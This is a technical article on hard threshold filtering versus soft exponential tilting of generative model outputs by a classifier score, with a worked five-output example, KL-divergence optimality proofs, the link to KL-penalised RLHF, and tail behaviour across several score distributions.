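# Hard and soft filtering of generative models by a classifier score

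## The two filters and the terms needed to compare them

A generative model produces text, images or other data by drawing at random from a probability distribution it learned from examples. The people who build or run such a model usually want only some of its possible outputs, such as answers without insults or proofs that are valid. A common approach is to use a second model, called a classifier, to score how acceptable each item is, and then apply a rule that turns the scores into a new distribution. A hard filter discards every item that scores below a cutoff. A soft filter keeps every item but makes high-scoring items more probable and low-scoring items less probable, using a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

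Both rules are applied to a model's finished outputs, during its training, and to its training data. For outputs, *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) takes as its target a language model's own distribution with a set of faulty strings removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to compensate. In training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a learned score of what people prefer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that, if the learned score is sound, the result is a soft filter built into the model. For training data, *STAR-1* (2025) builds a safety dataset with a hard filter, keeping only the 2,368 candidate examples that the language model GPT-4o rated a perfect 10 on all three criteria. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) applies a soft filter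 to robot data by giving each sample an exponential weight, clipped so that no sample dominates.

### The base distribution and the score

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens at each step. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore assigns a probability to every possible output, and these probabilities form the base distribution, P. For training data, P is instead the collection of documents, and drawing from it means picking a document at random.

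The score, s(x), is the number the classifier gives to output x, with higher scores for more acceptable outputs. "Classifier" is used broadly here. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) describe the same construction with a model of human preferences, an indicator of bad behaviour, or a verifier that predicts whether an answer is correct.

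The hard filter needs a threshold t. It keeps x only if s(x) is at least t:

Q(x) = P(x) / α if s(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

Here α is the acceptance rate, the share of the base distribution that passes the filter. Dividing by α makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

The soft filter, or exponential tilt, needs a tilt strength λ, which is zero or positive:

Q(x) = P(x) · exp(λ s(x)) / Z, where Z is the sum of P(x) · exp(λ s(x)) over all outputs.

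The normalising constant, Z, plays the same role for the soft filter as α does for the hard filter. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, note that for a yes-or-no filter the normalising constant is the acceptance rate. For a real language model nobody can compute Z exactly, because the sum runs over every possible text, and each prompt has its own Z. However, the ratio between the new probabilities of two outputs does not involve Z, so one can say how much a tilt favours one output over another without knowing it. Z must still be finite. It always is on a finite set of outputs, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out, but it may not be if the scores are unbounded.

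Romano (2026), in *The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics*, treats both filters as a single operation that multiplies every base probability by a non-negative weight and then renormalises. Zero weights exclude items, and positive weights shift probability among the rest. The hard filter uses only the weights 0 and 1. The soft filter has no zero weights, so any output that was possible under the base model remains possible, however bad its score, which matters to anyone worried about rare harmful outputs.

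The choice between the filters often depends on the kind of requirement. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, imagine a language model whose outputs should all be about sports, while half of them should mention a female character. The sports requirement applies to every output and leads to a hard filter. The requirement about female characters applies only to the average over outputs and leads to exponential weights. Their framework also accepts a classifier's real-valued scores in place of yes-or-no features.

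### Both filters on five outputs

Suppose a model can give only five replies to a prompt, A to E. The probabilities and scores below are made up. The hard filter has threshold t = 2, and the soft filter has tilt strength λ = 1.

| Reply | Base probability P | Score s | After the hard filter | P × exp(s) | After the soft filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.093 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.680 | 0.158 |
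| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.571 | 1.478 | 0.344 |
| D | 0.10 | 2 | 0.286 | 0.739 | 0.172 |
| E | 0.05 | 3 | 0.143 | 1.004 | 0.234 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 1.000 | Z = 4.301 | 1.000 |

(The last column adds up to 1 before rounding.)

C, D and E pass the hard filter, so α = 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35. Dividing their base probabilities by 0.35 gives the fourth column; for C, 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.571. The soft filter multiplies each base probability by exp(s), which is 1 for A, 2.718 for B, 7.389 for C and D, and 20.086 for E. The products add up to 4.301, and dividing each product by that sum gives the last column.

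Reply A, the worst of the five, was the most likely reply before filtering. The hard filter removes it, while the soft filter leaves it with a probability of about 0.09. Reply E, the best, has a higher probability under the soft filter (0.234) than under the hard one (0.143), because with a threshold at 2, E's extra point over C and D does not raise its probability.

Raising λ shifts the soft filter's probability towards the highest-scoring outputs. At λ = 3, E alone holds 76 per cent of the probability. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), the tilt returns the base distribution at λ = 0, and as λ goes to infinity, only the highest-scoring outputs that the base model can produce remain. The hard filter reaches the same two extremes when t is below every score and when t equals the maximum score, but the two filters give different distributions in between.

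When the score is always 0 or 1, the soft filter gives nearly the same result as the hard filter if λ is large. If a verifier gives 1 to C, D and E and 0 to A and B, a tilt with λ = 1 raises the accepted replies' share of the probability from 35 per cent to 59 per cent, and λ = 5 raises it to 98.8 per cent. Kruszewski and colleagues, whose verifier checks mathematical proofs, prove that this tilt becomes exactly the hard filter as λ tends to infinity.

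### Measuring how far a filter moves the distribution

The density ratio of an output is its probability after filtering divided by its base probability, Q(x)/P(x). Under the hard filter, every output that passes has the same ratio, 1/α, which here is 2.86. Under the soft filter, the ratio is exp(λs)/Z, which rises from 0.23 for A to 4.67 for E.

The KL divergence, D(Q||P), is the average of the natural logarithm of these density ratios over draws from Q, measured in nats. A value of zero means that the filter changed nothing. All survivors of the hard filter share the ratio 1/α, so D(Q||P) = log(1/α) = log(1/0.35) = 1.05 nats. For the soft filter, D(Q||P) is λ times the new average score, minus log Z, or 1.889 − 1.459 = 0.43 nats.

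Those two figures do not show that the soft filter is better, because the settings t = 2 and λ = 1 were arbitrary and raise the average score by different amounts. The average rises from 1.00 to 2.14 under the hard filter and only to 1.89 under the soft one. KL divergence is still especially important here because Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that each filter gives the distribution with the smallest divergence from P among all those that meet its requirement.

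When someone applies both filters, their divergences add. Romano shows that the divergence of any reweighting is log(1/α), for the items it excludes, plus the divergence caused by shifting probability among the remaining items. Cutting at t = 2 and then tilting the remaining items with λ = 1 gives a divergence of 1.05 + 0.09 = 1.14 nats.

The order of the two distributions matters. D(P||Q) averages over draws from the base rather than from the filtered distribution. For the hard filter it is infinite, because the base produces A and B and the filtered distribution never does. For the soft filter it is 0.46 nats, close to D(Q||P).

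Total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The hard filter moves all the probability below the threshold, so its distance is 1 − α = 0.65. The soft filter takes 0.307 from A and 0.092 from B, so its distance is 0.40. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation distance to at most the square root of half the KL divergence. This bound is 0.72 for the hard filter and 0.46 for the soft filter, slightly above the actual distances.

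### The scale of the score

A classifier's judgement can be expressed on several scales. We treat the scores in the example as logits. If p is the classifier's probability that a reply is acceptable, the logit is the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). C's logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.881 and a log probability of −0.127. C's percentile, the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than C, is 0.95.

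| Scale | Score of A | Score of C | Score of E | E's weight divided by A's, at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 2 | 3 | 20.1 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 1.57 |
| Log-probability | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.049 | 1.91 |
| Percentile | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

The hard filter depends only on the order of the scores, which is the same on all four scales. A threshold of 2 on the logit scale therefore keeps the same three replies as a threshold at C's value on any other row. The soft filter also depends on the distances between scores. As the last column shows, the same λ favours E over A by a factor of 20 on one scale and barely 1.5 on another, so a tilt strength means little unless the scale is known. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because dividing by Z cancels it, but doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ.

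In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) used a toxicity classifier's logit for "non-toxic" as the score in a small experiment. They wanted to find bad outputs to train against, so they reversed both filters to favor low scores. Their soft filter has a minus sign in the exponent, and their hard filter keeps only outputs that score below a cutoff.

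When the score is the logarithm of the classifier's probability p, the tilt multiplies P(x) by p raised to the power λ. At λ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and if the classifier's probabilities are right, the result is the base distribution conditional on the item being acceptable. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this case for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Strengths above 1 often make the image fit the request better but move it further from the base distribution. Some weights that do not look exponential are also tilts. *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2026) rescales its scores to lie between 0 and 1 and weights each synthetic training example by the square of the result, which is a tilt with λ = 2 on the logarithm of the rescaled score.

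Percentiles discard the classifier's own units altogether. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) converts scores this way, so that under the base distribution they spread evenly between 0 and 1. A threshold at percentile u then accepts a share 1 − u, whatever the classifier. (Five replies are too few for this to hold: C and D between them carry 30 per cent of the base distribution at a single score.)

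### What neither filter can change

C and D have the same score. C is twice as likely as D before filtering (0.20 against 0.10), and it stays twice as likely after the hard filter (0.571 against 0.286) and the soft one (0.344 against 0.172). This holds for any two outputs with equal scores, because each filter multiplies the base probability by a factor that depends only on the score, and equal factors cancel in the ratio. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) observes that most methods for aligning a language model with a reward also multiply the base probability by a non-decreasing function of the reward. Those methods therefore also preserve the ratio between outputs with equal rewards.

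A filter changes the distribution of outputs only by changing the distribution of scores. One could sample from either filtered distribution by first drawing a score from the filtered scores, then drawing an output from the base model's outputs with that score. The second step is the same for both filters and for no filter at all. The KL divergence and the total variation distance are therefore the same whether computed over outputs or over scores, so one can compute them from the distributions of scores without enumerating the possible outputs.

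The two filters differ in how they affect the relative probabilities of scores that pass the hard filter. In the base distribution, a score of 3 is one-sixth as likely as a score of 2. The hard filter keeps this ratio because both scores pass. The soft filter multiplies the relative probability by e for each additional point, so a score of 3 becomes nearly half as likely as a score of 2.

Now suppose that D is C with a subtle error that the classifier misses. Both filters raise D's probability, from 0.10 to 0.286 or 0.172, and neither makes D less likely relative to C. Changing the threshold or tilt strength can't separate C and D, but using a different score could.

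## Why each filter is the smallest change that meets its own requirement

The hard and soft filters both minimise D(Q||P), the KL divergence of the new distribution Q from the base P, but they meet different requirements. If every output must score at least t, the closest distribution to the base is P_t, the base after the hard filter. If only the average score must reach some level m, the closest is P_λ, the base after the soft filter. A soft filter is also the best possible result of RLHF, which rewards a model for a high score and penalises its KL divergence from the base. The proofs for both filters use the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

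### When every output must score at least t

Many distributions meet this requirement. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025) point out that a model could meet it just by always producing the same acceptable text, so they also ask that it distort the base model as little as possible.

Take any distribution Q that gives no probability to outputs below t. Every output that Q can produce passes the filter, so P_t(x) = P(x)/α for all of them, and

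log(Q(x)/P(x)) = log(Q(x)/P_t(x)) + log(1/α).

Averaging over draws from Q gives

D(Q||P) = D(Q||P_t) + log(1/α).

The term log(1/α) is the same for every Q, and D(Q||P_t) is zero only when Q is the hard filter. So the hard filter is the only minimiser, and the minimum is log(1/α). Kim and colleagues give this proof for any yes-or-no requirement.

For the five replies A to E with t = 2, a model that always gives reply E has a divergence of log(1/0.05) = 3.00 nats. Meeting the requirement accounts for 1.05 of those nats, and the other 1.95 come from needlessly dropping C and D.

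The result depends on measuring change by KL divergence. Suppose a filter removed A and B and gave all of their probability to E, leaving C at 0.20, D at 0.10 and E at 0.70. Its total variation distance from the base would be 0.65, the same as the hard filter's, but its KL divergence would be 1.85 nats instead of 1.05 because it changes the relative probabilities of C, D and E. Kim and colleagues explain why relative probabilities matter with two sentences about where people first cultivated potatoes. If the base model makes "South America" 100 times more likely than "Africa" and both sentences pass, the ratio is still 100 after hard filtering, so the filter has not damaged the model's knowledge.

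### When only the average score must reach m

The definition of the tilt gives log(P_λ(x)/P(x)) = λs(x) − log Z(λ). The same steps as before then lead to

D(Q||P) = D(Q||P_λ) + λE_Q[s] − log Z(λ),

where E_Q[s] is the average score under Q. This holds for any Q with a finite average score and any λ for which Z is finite.

Suppose m is above the base's average score (otherwise the base already meets the requirement). Choose λ so that the tilt's average score is exactly m, which makes λ positive. Any Q that meets the requirement has E_Q[s] ≥ m, so its divergence from the base is at least λm − log Z(λ). The tilt's divergence equals this bound, as setting Q = P_λ confirms. Any other Q that meets the requirement has a larger divergence, because D(Q||P_λ) is positive and adds to the bound.

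*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this result and several related ones from a single equation, without the calculus that textbooks normally use. It also shows when a suitable λ exists. For a finite set of outputs, a tilt can reach any average strictly between the lowest and highest scores.

To find λ, Khalifa and colleagues draw a large sample from the base model, weight each output by exp(λs), and compute the weighted average score. They adjust λ until the squared error between that average and the target falls below 0.01. Their theorem also covers requiring both a minimum score for every output and a higher average. The closest distribution to the base model is then the hard-filtered one, with its outputs reweighted by exp(λs).

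### The same tilt as the answer to a KL penalty

Instead of fixing the average score, one can put a price on divergence. The objective is then to maximise

E_Q[s] − β D(Q||P),

where β is a positive number that sets the price. Dividing the tilt's identity by λ, setting β = 1/λ and rearranging gives

E_Q[s] − β D(Q||P) = β log Z(1/β) − β D(Q||P_λ).

Only the last term depends on Q, and it is best at zero, when Q is the tilt with λ = 1/β. With β = 1, the five-reply example gives these values:

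| Distribution | Average score | KL divergence | Score minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hard filter, t = 2 | 2.14 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Always reply E | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Tilt, λ = 1 | 1.89 | 0.43 | 1.46 |

The tilt's 1.46 is log Z, and no other distribution can beat it.

Here β is the number of points the average score must rise to offset one more nat of divergence. Conversely, λ is the number of extra nats of divergence per point when the tilt's average score rises slightly. Fixing m therefore gives the same family of distributions as fixing β, but the two are not interchangeable across prompts because each prompt has its own base distribution. A single β produces a different average score for each prompt, while a single m requires a different λ for each.

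Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, the best model produces only the highest-scoring text, or only the texts tied for the highest score. They call this distribution collapse, and say it would happen even with a perfect score and perfect training, because the objective doesn't reward variety. They interpret the tilt that results from adding the penalty as a Bayesian update, with the base as the prior and exp(s/β) as the evidence. They conclude that choosing the target distribution and reaching it are separate problems, and that training with a KL penalty is one way to reach it.

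The hard filter also follows from the same objective. If passing outputs score 0 and failing outputs score minus infinity, the weight exp(s/β) is 1 or 0, and the best distribution is P_t whatever the value of β. With the same KL penalty, the score therefore determines whether the result is the hard or the soft filter.

### The extra cost of the hard filter at equal average score

The tilt's identity also gives the exact difference in cost between the two filters when they achieve the same average. Set Q = P_t and choose λ so that the tilt has the hard filter's average score. Then

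D(P_t||P) = D(P_t||P_λ) + D(P_λ||P).

The hard filter's KL divergence from the original model exceeds that of the tilt with the same average score by D(P_t||P_λ). In the example, the hard filter at t = 2 has a divergence of 1.05 nats and the tilt with the same average, λ = 1.38, has 0.73, so D(P_t||P_λ) is 0.32 nats. The difference disappears only if every output passes or t is the highest possible score.

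The same equation applies to any other way of selecting outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. When the base scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence was at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilt's at the same average score. The equation implies that this gap cannot be negative.

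This comparison favours the tilt because it holds fixed the quantity that the tilt is designed for. The tilt that changes the model by 0.73 nats still gives A and B 15 per cent of the probability, so its smaller change doesn't help someone who can't accept A or B at all.

### When a small share of outputs may fail

Many real requirements are somewhere in between, such as "at most 5 per cent of outputs may score below t". If the permitted share is ε and the base has a share 1 − α below t, nothing has to change when ε is at least 1 − α. Otherwise, the closest distribution multiplies the base probability of every output below t by ε/(1 − α), and that of every other output by (1 − ε)/α.

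Call this distribution P_ε, and let q be the share that some other distribution Q puts below t. Then

D(Q||P) = D(Q||P_ε) + q log(ε/(1 − α)) + (1 − q) log((1 − ε)/α).

The logarithm multiplying q is negative and the one multiplying 1 − q is positive, so the size of the change falls as q rises. The largest permitted q is ε, which is the value of q for P_ε. Every other permitted Q makes a larger change than P_ε does.

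With t = 2 and ε = 0.05, A and B each keep 7.7 per cent of their base probability, while C, D and E become 2.71 times as likely. The KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.82 nats. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises it to 0.99 nats, and as ε goes to zero the distribution approaches the hard-filtered distribution, whose divergence is 1.05 nats.

The two-weight filter is also a tilt, but of a yes-or-no score that records only whether an output passes. At ε = 0.05 its tilt strength is log(2.71/0.077) = 3.56. Because it ignores how far an output is above or below t, it can reach a given failure rate with a smaller change to the distribution than an ordinary tilt needs. The tilt with λ = 1.38 left 15 per cent of outputs below the threshold with a change of 0.73 nats, while the two-weight filter achieves the same failure rate with a change of 0.53 nats.

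Philosophers know the two-weight filter as Jeffrey's rule, a way to revise beliefs when evidence changes the probability of an event without making it certain. The rule changes the event's probability but preserves the relative probabilities of the possibilities within the event, and of those outside it. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) credits May with the observation, in 1976, that minimising a relative information measure leads to the same rule. However, the paper rejects minimisation as the rule's justification, because a natural generalisation to evidence that only sets lower bounds on probabilities does not always give the smallest divergence. For a single threshold, preserving relative probabilities and minimising divergence give the same filter.

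### Accepting outputs with a calibrated probability

Suppose a classifier gives each output x a probability c(x) of being acceptable, and suppose these probabilities are correct. One could draw x from the base and keep it with probability c(x), in effect tossing a biased coin for each output. The chance of drawing x and keeping it is P(x)c(x), so the kept outputs follow

Q(x) = P(x)c(x) / C, where C is the sum of P(x)c(x) over all outputs.

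The soft filter tilts the base distribution by log c with λ = 1, so its output distribution maximises the average of log c(x) minus the KL divergence from the base distribution, with β = 1. By Bayes' rule, this output distribution is the base distribution conditional on acceptability.

*Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* describes several kinds of target in terms of random acceptance. Under a strict constraint, each output's acceptance probability is either 0 or 1. A classifier supplies its own probabilities, and for a reward model with score s, the acceptance probability is exp(λs) divided by the largest value exp(λs) can take. Any tilt with a bounded score can therefore be treated as a filter that randomly keeps or rejects each output.

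Even when c is correct, a kept output can still be unacceptable. If the logits in the five-reply example are right, A is acceptable 50 per cent of the time, B 73 per cent, C and D 88 per cent, and E 95 per cent. These figures can be read as the share of readers who would approve each reply. Keeping replies with these probabilities lowers the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.29, which still leaves A the most likely reply. The KL divergence is only 0.03 nats. The chance that a new reader approves a reply rises from 69 to 74 per cent, while the hard filter at t = 2 raises it to 89 per cent.

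This is because the coin toss is separate from the reader's verdict. The filter reproduces the mix of replies that readers would approve, including the As that some of them like, but it doesn't check individual replies with a reader. If an actual reader judged each reply and discarded the ones they disliked, the kept replies would have the same distribution, but that reader would approve of all of them. Calibrated acceptance is therefore the right choice for someone who wants a faithful sample of the base model's acceptable outputs, but a weak one for someone who mainly wants few bad outputs.

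### What happens when a whole batch must reach the average

The tilt also appears without anyone choosing an exponential weight or a KL penalty. Suppose someone draws n outputs independently from the base and keeps the batch only if its average score is at least m, regardless of the individual scores, where m is above the base's average. By the conditional limit theorem, the distribution of one output from a kept batch approaches the tilt whose average score is m as n grows.

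Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, prove a version in which the batch average equals m exactly. Their argument has three steps:

1. Replace the base with a tilt of any strength λ. The probability of each batch changes by the factor exp(λ × total score) / Z(λ)^n.
2. All batches with the same total score get the same factor, so their relative probabilities do not change. Once we know the total, it makes no difference whether the outputs came from the base or from the tilt.
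3. Choose the λ for which the tilt's average is m. For this tilt, a batch average of m is what one would expect anyway, so learning it tells us almost nothing about any single output in a large batch. Each output therefore follows approximately the tilt.

They also give Lanford's 1973 result for averages within a range. If the whole range lies above the base's average, the tilt's average is the bottom of the range, because higher averages are exponentially rarer in large batches. Requiring an average of at least m therefore leads to the same tilt as requiring exactly m.

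For the five replies with m = 2, we can compute the distribution of one reply's score in a kept batch:

| Batch size | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Share of batches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.712 | 0.203 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.592 | 0.257 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.131 | 0.546 | 0.272 | 0.0009 |
| Limit: tilt with λ = 1.15 | 0.069 | 0.137 | 0.520 | 0.275 | – |

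A batch of one gives the hard filter with t = m. In larger batches, high scores can offset low ones, so low-scoring replies reappear, and by n = 10 the distribution is close to the tilt. The last column shows why this is impractical as a sampling method.

The shrinking share of kept batches also gives a reason to measure change by KL divergence. Sanov's theorem, the starting point of *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (Csiszar, Cover and Choi, 1987), puts the chance that a batch of n outputs meets a requirement at roughly exp(−nD), where D is the smallest KL divergence from the base among the distributions that meet it. If every output must pass, the chance is exactly α^n = exp(−n log(1/α)), so D is log(1/α), the hard filter's divergence. In the example, D is 1.05 nats per output when every score must be at least 2, and 0.55 when the average must be 2. The distribution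 with the smallest divergence is the most likely way for the base model to meet the requirement by chance.

Imre Csiszár extended the theorem to much more general requirements in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984). Csiszár and colleagues state a version in which any fixed number of outputs from a very large batch behave like independent draws from the closest distribution. The whole batch can't behave this way, because independent draws from the tilt would miss the required average about half the time. *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) gives an explicit bound on how fast the number of outputs can grow with the batch size before the approximation fails.

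The theorem can fail when a batch must have an exact average. Van Campenhout and Cover note that if the only possible scores are 0, π and 5, a batch can average exactly π only if every item scores π. Requiring an average of at least m avoids this problem. Heavy tails are a more serious exception. If very high scores become rare more slowly than exponentially, Z is infinite for every positive λ, so there is no tilt for the outputs to approach. A large batch then typically reaches a high average because one output has an enormous score, while the rest look like ordinary draws from the base.

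## What each filter does to the mean, the variance and the tails

A hard filter and a soft filter can produce the same average score with very different outputs. Suppose a model's scores follow the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. If a hard filter keeps the top 10 per cent of outputs, their average score is 1.755, the same as for a soft filter with λ = 1.755. But the soft filter gives about a third of its outputs scores below the hard filter's threshold, and produces scores above 4 about 39 times as often as the hard filter does.

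Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely the scores spread. The tails are the two ends of the distribution, where the lowest and highest scores lie.

### Mean and variance of the soft filter

The derivative of the normalising constant Z(λ) with respect to λ is

Z′(λ) = sum of P(x) · s(x) · exp(λ s(x)).

Dividing P(x) · exp(λ s(x)) by Z(λ) gives the tilted probability of x. With E_λ for an average over the tilted distribution, the derivative of log Z is therefore the tilt's mean:

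d/dλ log Z(λ) = Z′(λ) / Z(λ) = E_λ[s].

Differentiating once more gives the tilt's variance:

d²/dλ² log Z(λ) = Z″(λ) / Z(λ) − (Z′(λ) / Z(λ))² = E_λ[s²] − (E_λ[s])².

Both steps require Z to be finite on a small interval around λ. Since variance is never negative, increasing λ never lowers the mean.

For the five replies A to E, log Z(λ) is log(0.40 + 0.25e^λ + 0.30e^(2λ) + 0.05e^(3λ)). Its first and second derivatives give a mean of 1.00 and a variance of 0.90 at λ = 0, and a mean of 1.89 and a variance of 0.75 at λ = 1. Between these two points, the variance rises to 0.94 at about λ = 0.3 before it falls.

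The third derivative of log Z explains this, because it is the rate at which the variance changes with λ. It equals the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the distribution has a long upper tail and negative when it has a long lower tail. The five replies start with a longer upper tail, because E scores two points above the mean and no reply scores two points below it. As the tilt moves probability towards E, the lower tail becomes the longer one and the variance starts to fall.

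For standard normal scores, log Z(λ) = λ²/2. The filtered scores have mean λ and variance 1 for every λ, and the third derivative of log Z is zero. The soft filter shifts the whole bell curve right by λ without changing its shape.

### Mean and variance of the hard filter

For scores with density p(s), the mean after a hard filter is

E[s | s ≥ t] = (1/α) · ∫ s p(s) ds, with the integral running from t upwards.

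The variance is the same integral with s² in place of s, minus the square of this mean. One can evaluate both directly, but Lin's *Why does the variance shrink when you truncate a normal distribution?* uses a shorter method based on the tilt.

Suppose someone tilts the hard-filtered distribution by λ. Let α(λ) be the share of the tilted base that scores at least t, so that α(0) is the ordinary acceptance rate α. The new normalising constant is Z(λ) · α(λ) / α, and its logarithm is

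log Z(λ) + log α(λ) − log α.

The first two derivatives of this logarithm at λ = 0 are the mean and variance of the hard-filtered distribution. The derivatives of log Z(λ) are those of the base, and log α is a constant. So

mean after the hard filter = base mean + first derivative of log α(λ) at λ = 0,

variance after the hard filter = base variance + second derivative of log α(λ) at λ = 0.

For standard normal scores, the tilt shifts the distribution by λ, so α(λ) is the probability that a standard normal score is at least t − λ. At λ = 0, the first derivative of log α(λ) is the hazard rate h, which is the density of scores at the threshold t divided by the share α of scores above it. The second derivative there is −h(h − t). The hard filter therefore gives a mean of h and a variance of 1 − h(h − t).

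Keeping the top 10 per cent of a standard normal distribution puts the threshold at t = 1.282, where the density is 0.1755. The mean of the kept samples is then 0.1755 / 0.1 = 1.755, and their variance is 1 − 1.755 × (1.755 − 1.282) = 0.17.

If the scores follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, their density is exp(−s) for s > 0. Then α(λ) = exp(−(1 − λ)t), so log α(λ) is linear in λ with slope t. A hard filter therefore raises the mean by t and leaves the variance at 1.

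### Four base distributions compared at equal average score

In each case below, the hard filter keeps the top-scoring 10 per cent of outputs, and λ is chosen so that the soft filter has the same mean. The last column gives the share of outputs that score above the 99.9th percentile of base outputs.

| Base distribution | Filter | Mean | Variance | KL divergence (nats) | Share below t | Share above the 1-in-1,000 mark |
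|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.1% |
| Standard normal | Hard, t = 1.28 | 1.755 | 0.17 | 2.30 | 0 | 1% |
| Standard normal | Soft, λ = 1.755 | 1.755 | 1 | 1.54 | 32% | 9.1% |
| Exponential, rate 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.1% |
| Exponential, rate 1 | Hard, t = 2.30 | 3.30 | 1 | 2.30 | 0 | 1% |
| Exponential, rate 1 | Soft, λ = 0.697 | 3.30 | 10.9 | 1.11 | 50% | 12.3% |
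| Uniform, 0 to 1 | None | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0 | 90% | 0.1% |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | Hard, t = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.00083 | 2.30 | 0 | 1% |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | Soft, λ = 20 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 2.00 | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Pareto, index 3 | None | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 90% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, index 3 | Hard, t = 2.15 | 3.23 | 3.48 | 2.30 | 0 | 1% |
| Pareto, index 3 | Soft | No tilt exists | – | – | – | – |

The hard filter's KL divergence is log 10 = 2.30 nats in all four cases, since α is the same. For normal scores, the soft filter's divergence is λ²/2 = 1.54.

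When the base model's scores are normally distributed, the hard filter concentrates the outputs in a narrow band just above the threshold, while the soft filter keeps the base model's spread. Only 0.003 per cent of the base model's outputs score above 4. The hard filter raises this to 0.03 per cent and the soft filter to 1.2 per cent.

At equal KL divergence from the base, the soft filter has a higher mean than the hard filter on all three bases. A tilt with λ = 2.15 matches the hard filter's divergence of 2.30 nats, and its mean is 2.15 instead of 1.755. It still leaves 19 per cent of outputs below 1.28, and 3.2 per cent now score above 4. At 2.30 nats, the soft filter's mean would be 4.89 on the exponential base, compared with 3.30 for the hard filter, and 0.963 on the uniform base, compared with 0.95.

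The exponential base shows the largest difference in spread. After the hard filter, the amount by which a score exceeds the threshold has the same exponential distribution as the original scores, so the variance is still 1. The soft filter multiplies exp(−s) by exp(λs), which gives an exponential distribution with the slower rate 1 − λ, mean 1/(1 − λ) and variance 1/(1 − λ)². Half of its outputs score below the hard filter's threshold, but very high scores in the other half offset these low scores in the mean.

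Uniform scores cannot exceed 1, so the soft filter has no long upper tail to draw on. With λ = 20, most of the probability lies just below 1. The variance is three times the hard filter's but only 3 per cent of the base's. (The large λ reflects the narrow range of the scores. The tilt favours a score of 1 over a score of 0.9 by a factor of only 7.4.)

For the Pareto base, the share of outputs scoring above u is u^(−3) for u ≥ 1. The hard filter produces the same distribution with every score multiplied by 2.15, so the variance grows by a factor of 2.15², or 4.64. The soft filter fails because Z is infinite for every positive λ.

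### The lower and upper tails

A hard filter removes the lower tail, which is every output scoring below the threshold t. The share of outputs above any level u ≥ t becomes the base share divided by the acceptance rate α, so the upper tail grows but keeps its shape. At an acceptance rate of 10 per cent, a one-in-a-million output that passes becomes a one-in-100,000 output, however high its score.

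Under a soft filter, the density ratio is exp(λs)/Z, which has no upper limit if the scores have none. For normal scores with λ = 1.755, it takes these values:

| Score | Soft filter's density ratio | Hard filter's density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.28 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 2.19 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 240 | 10 |

Every output that scores at least u has a density ratio of at least exp(λu)/Z, so the tilt multiplies the share of outputs above u by at least that factor. It multiplies the share below u by at most the same factor. In the normal example, the share of outputs scoring below −1 falls from 16 per cent to 0.3 per cent. A stronger tilt can make this share arbitrarily small, but never zero.

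*Best-of-Tails* (2026), which studies filters of this kind for language models, warns that shifting probability into the high-reward tail can let rare, extreme scores dominate the result. Whether the shift helps depends on whether the score is still accurate in that tail.

The table also shows that the hard filter has the higher density ratio between 1.28 and 2.19, and the soft filter has the higher ratio outside that range. This pattern holds for any base if the two filters have the same average and the tilt exists. The hard filter has no probability below t. Above t its ratio is constant while the soft filter's rises, so the two ratios can cross at most once. They must cross at some score s*, because otherwise one filter would have too much total probability or too high an average. The crossing is at 5.02 for the exponential base and 0.965 for the uniform one.

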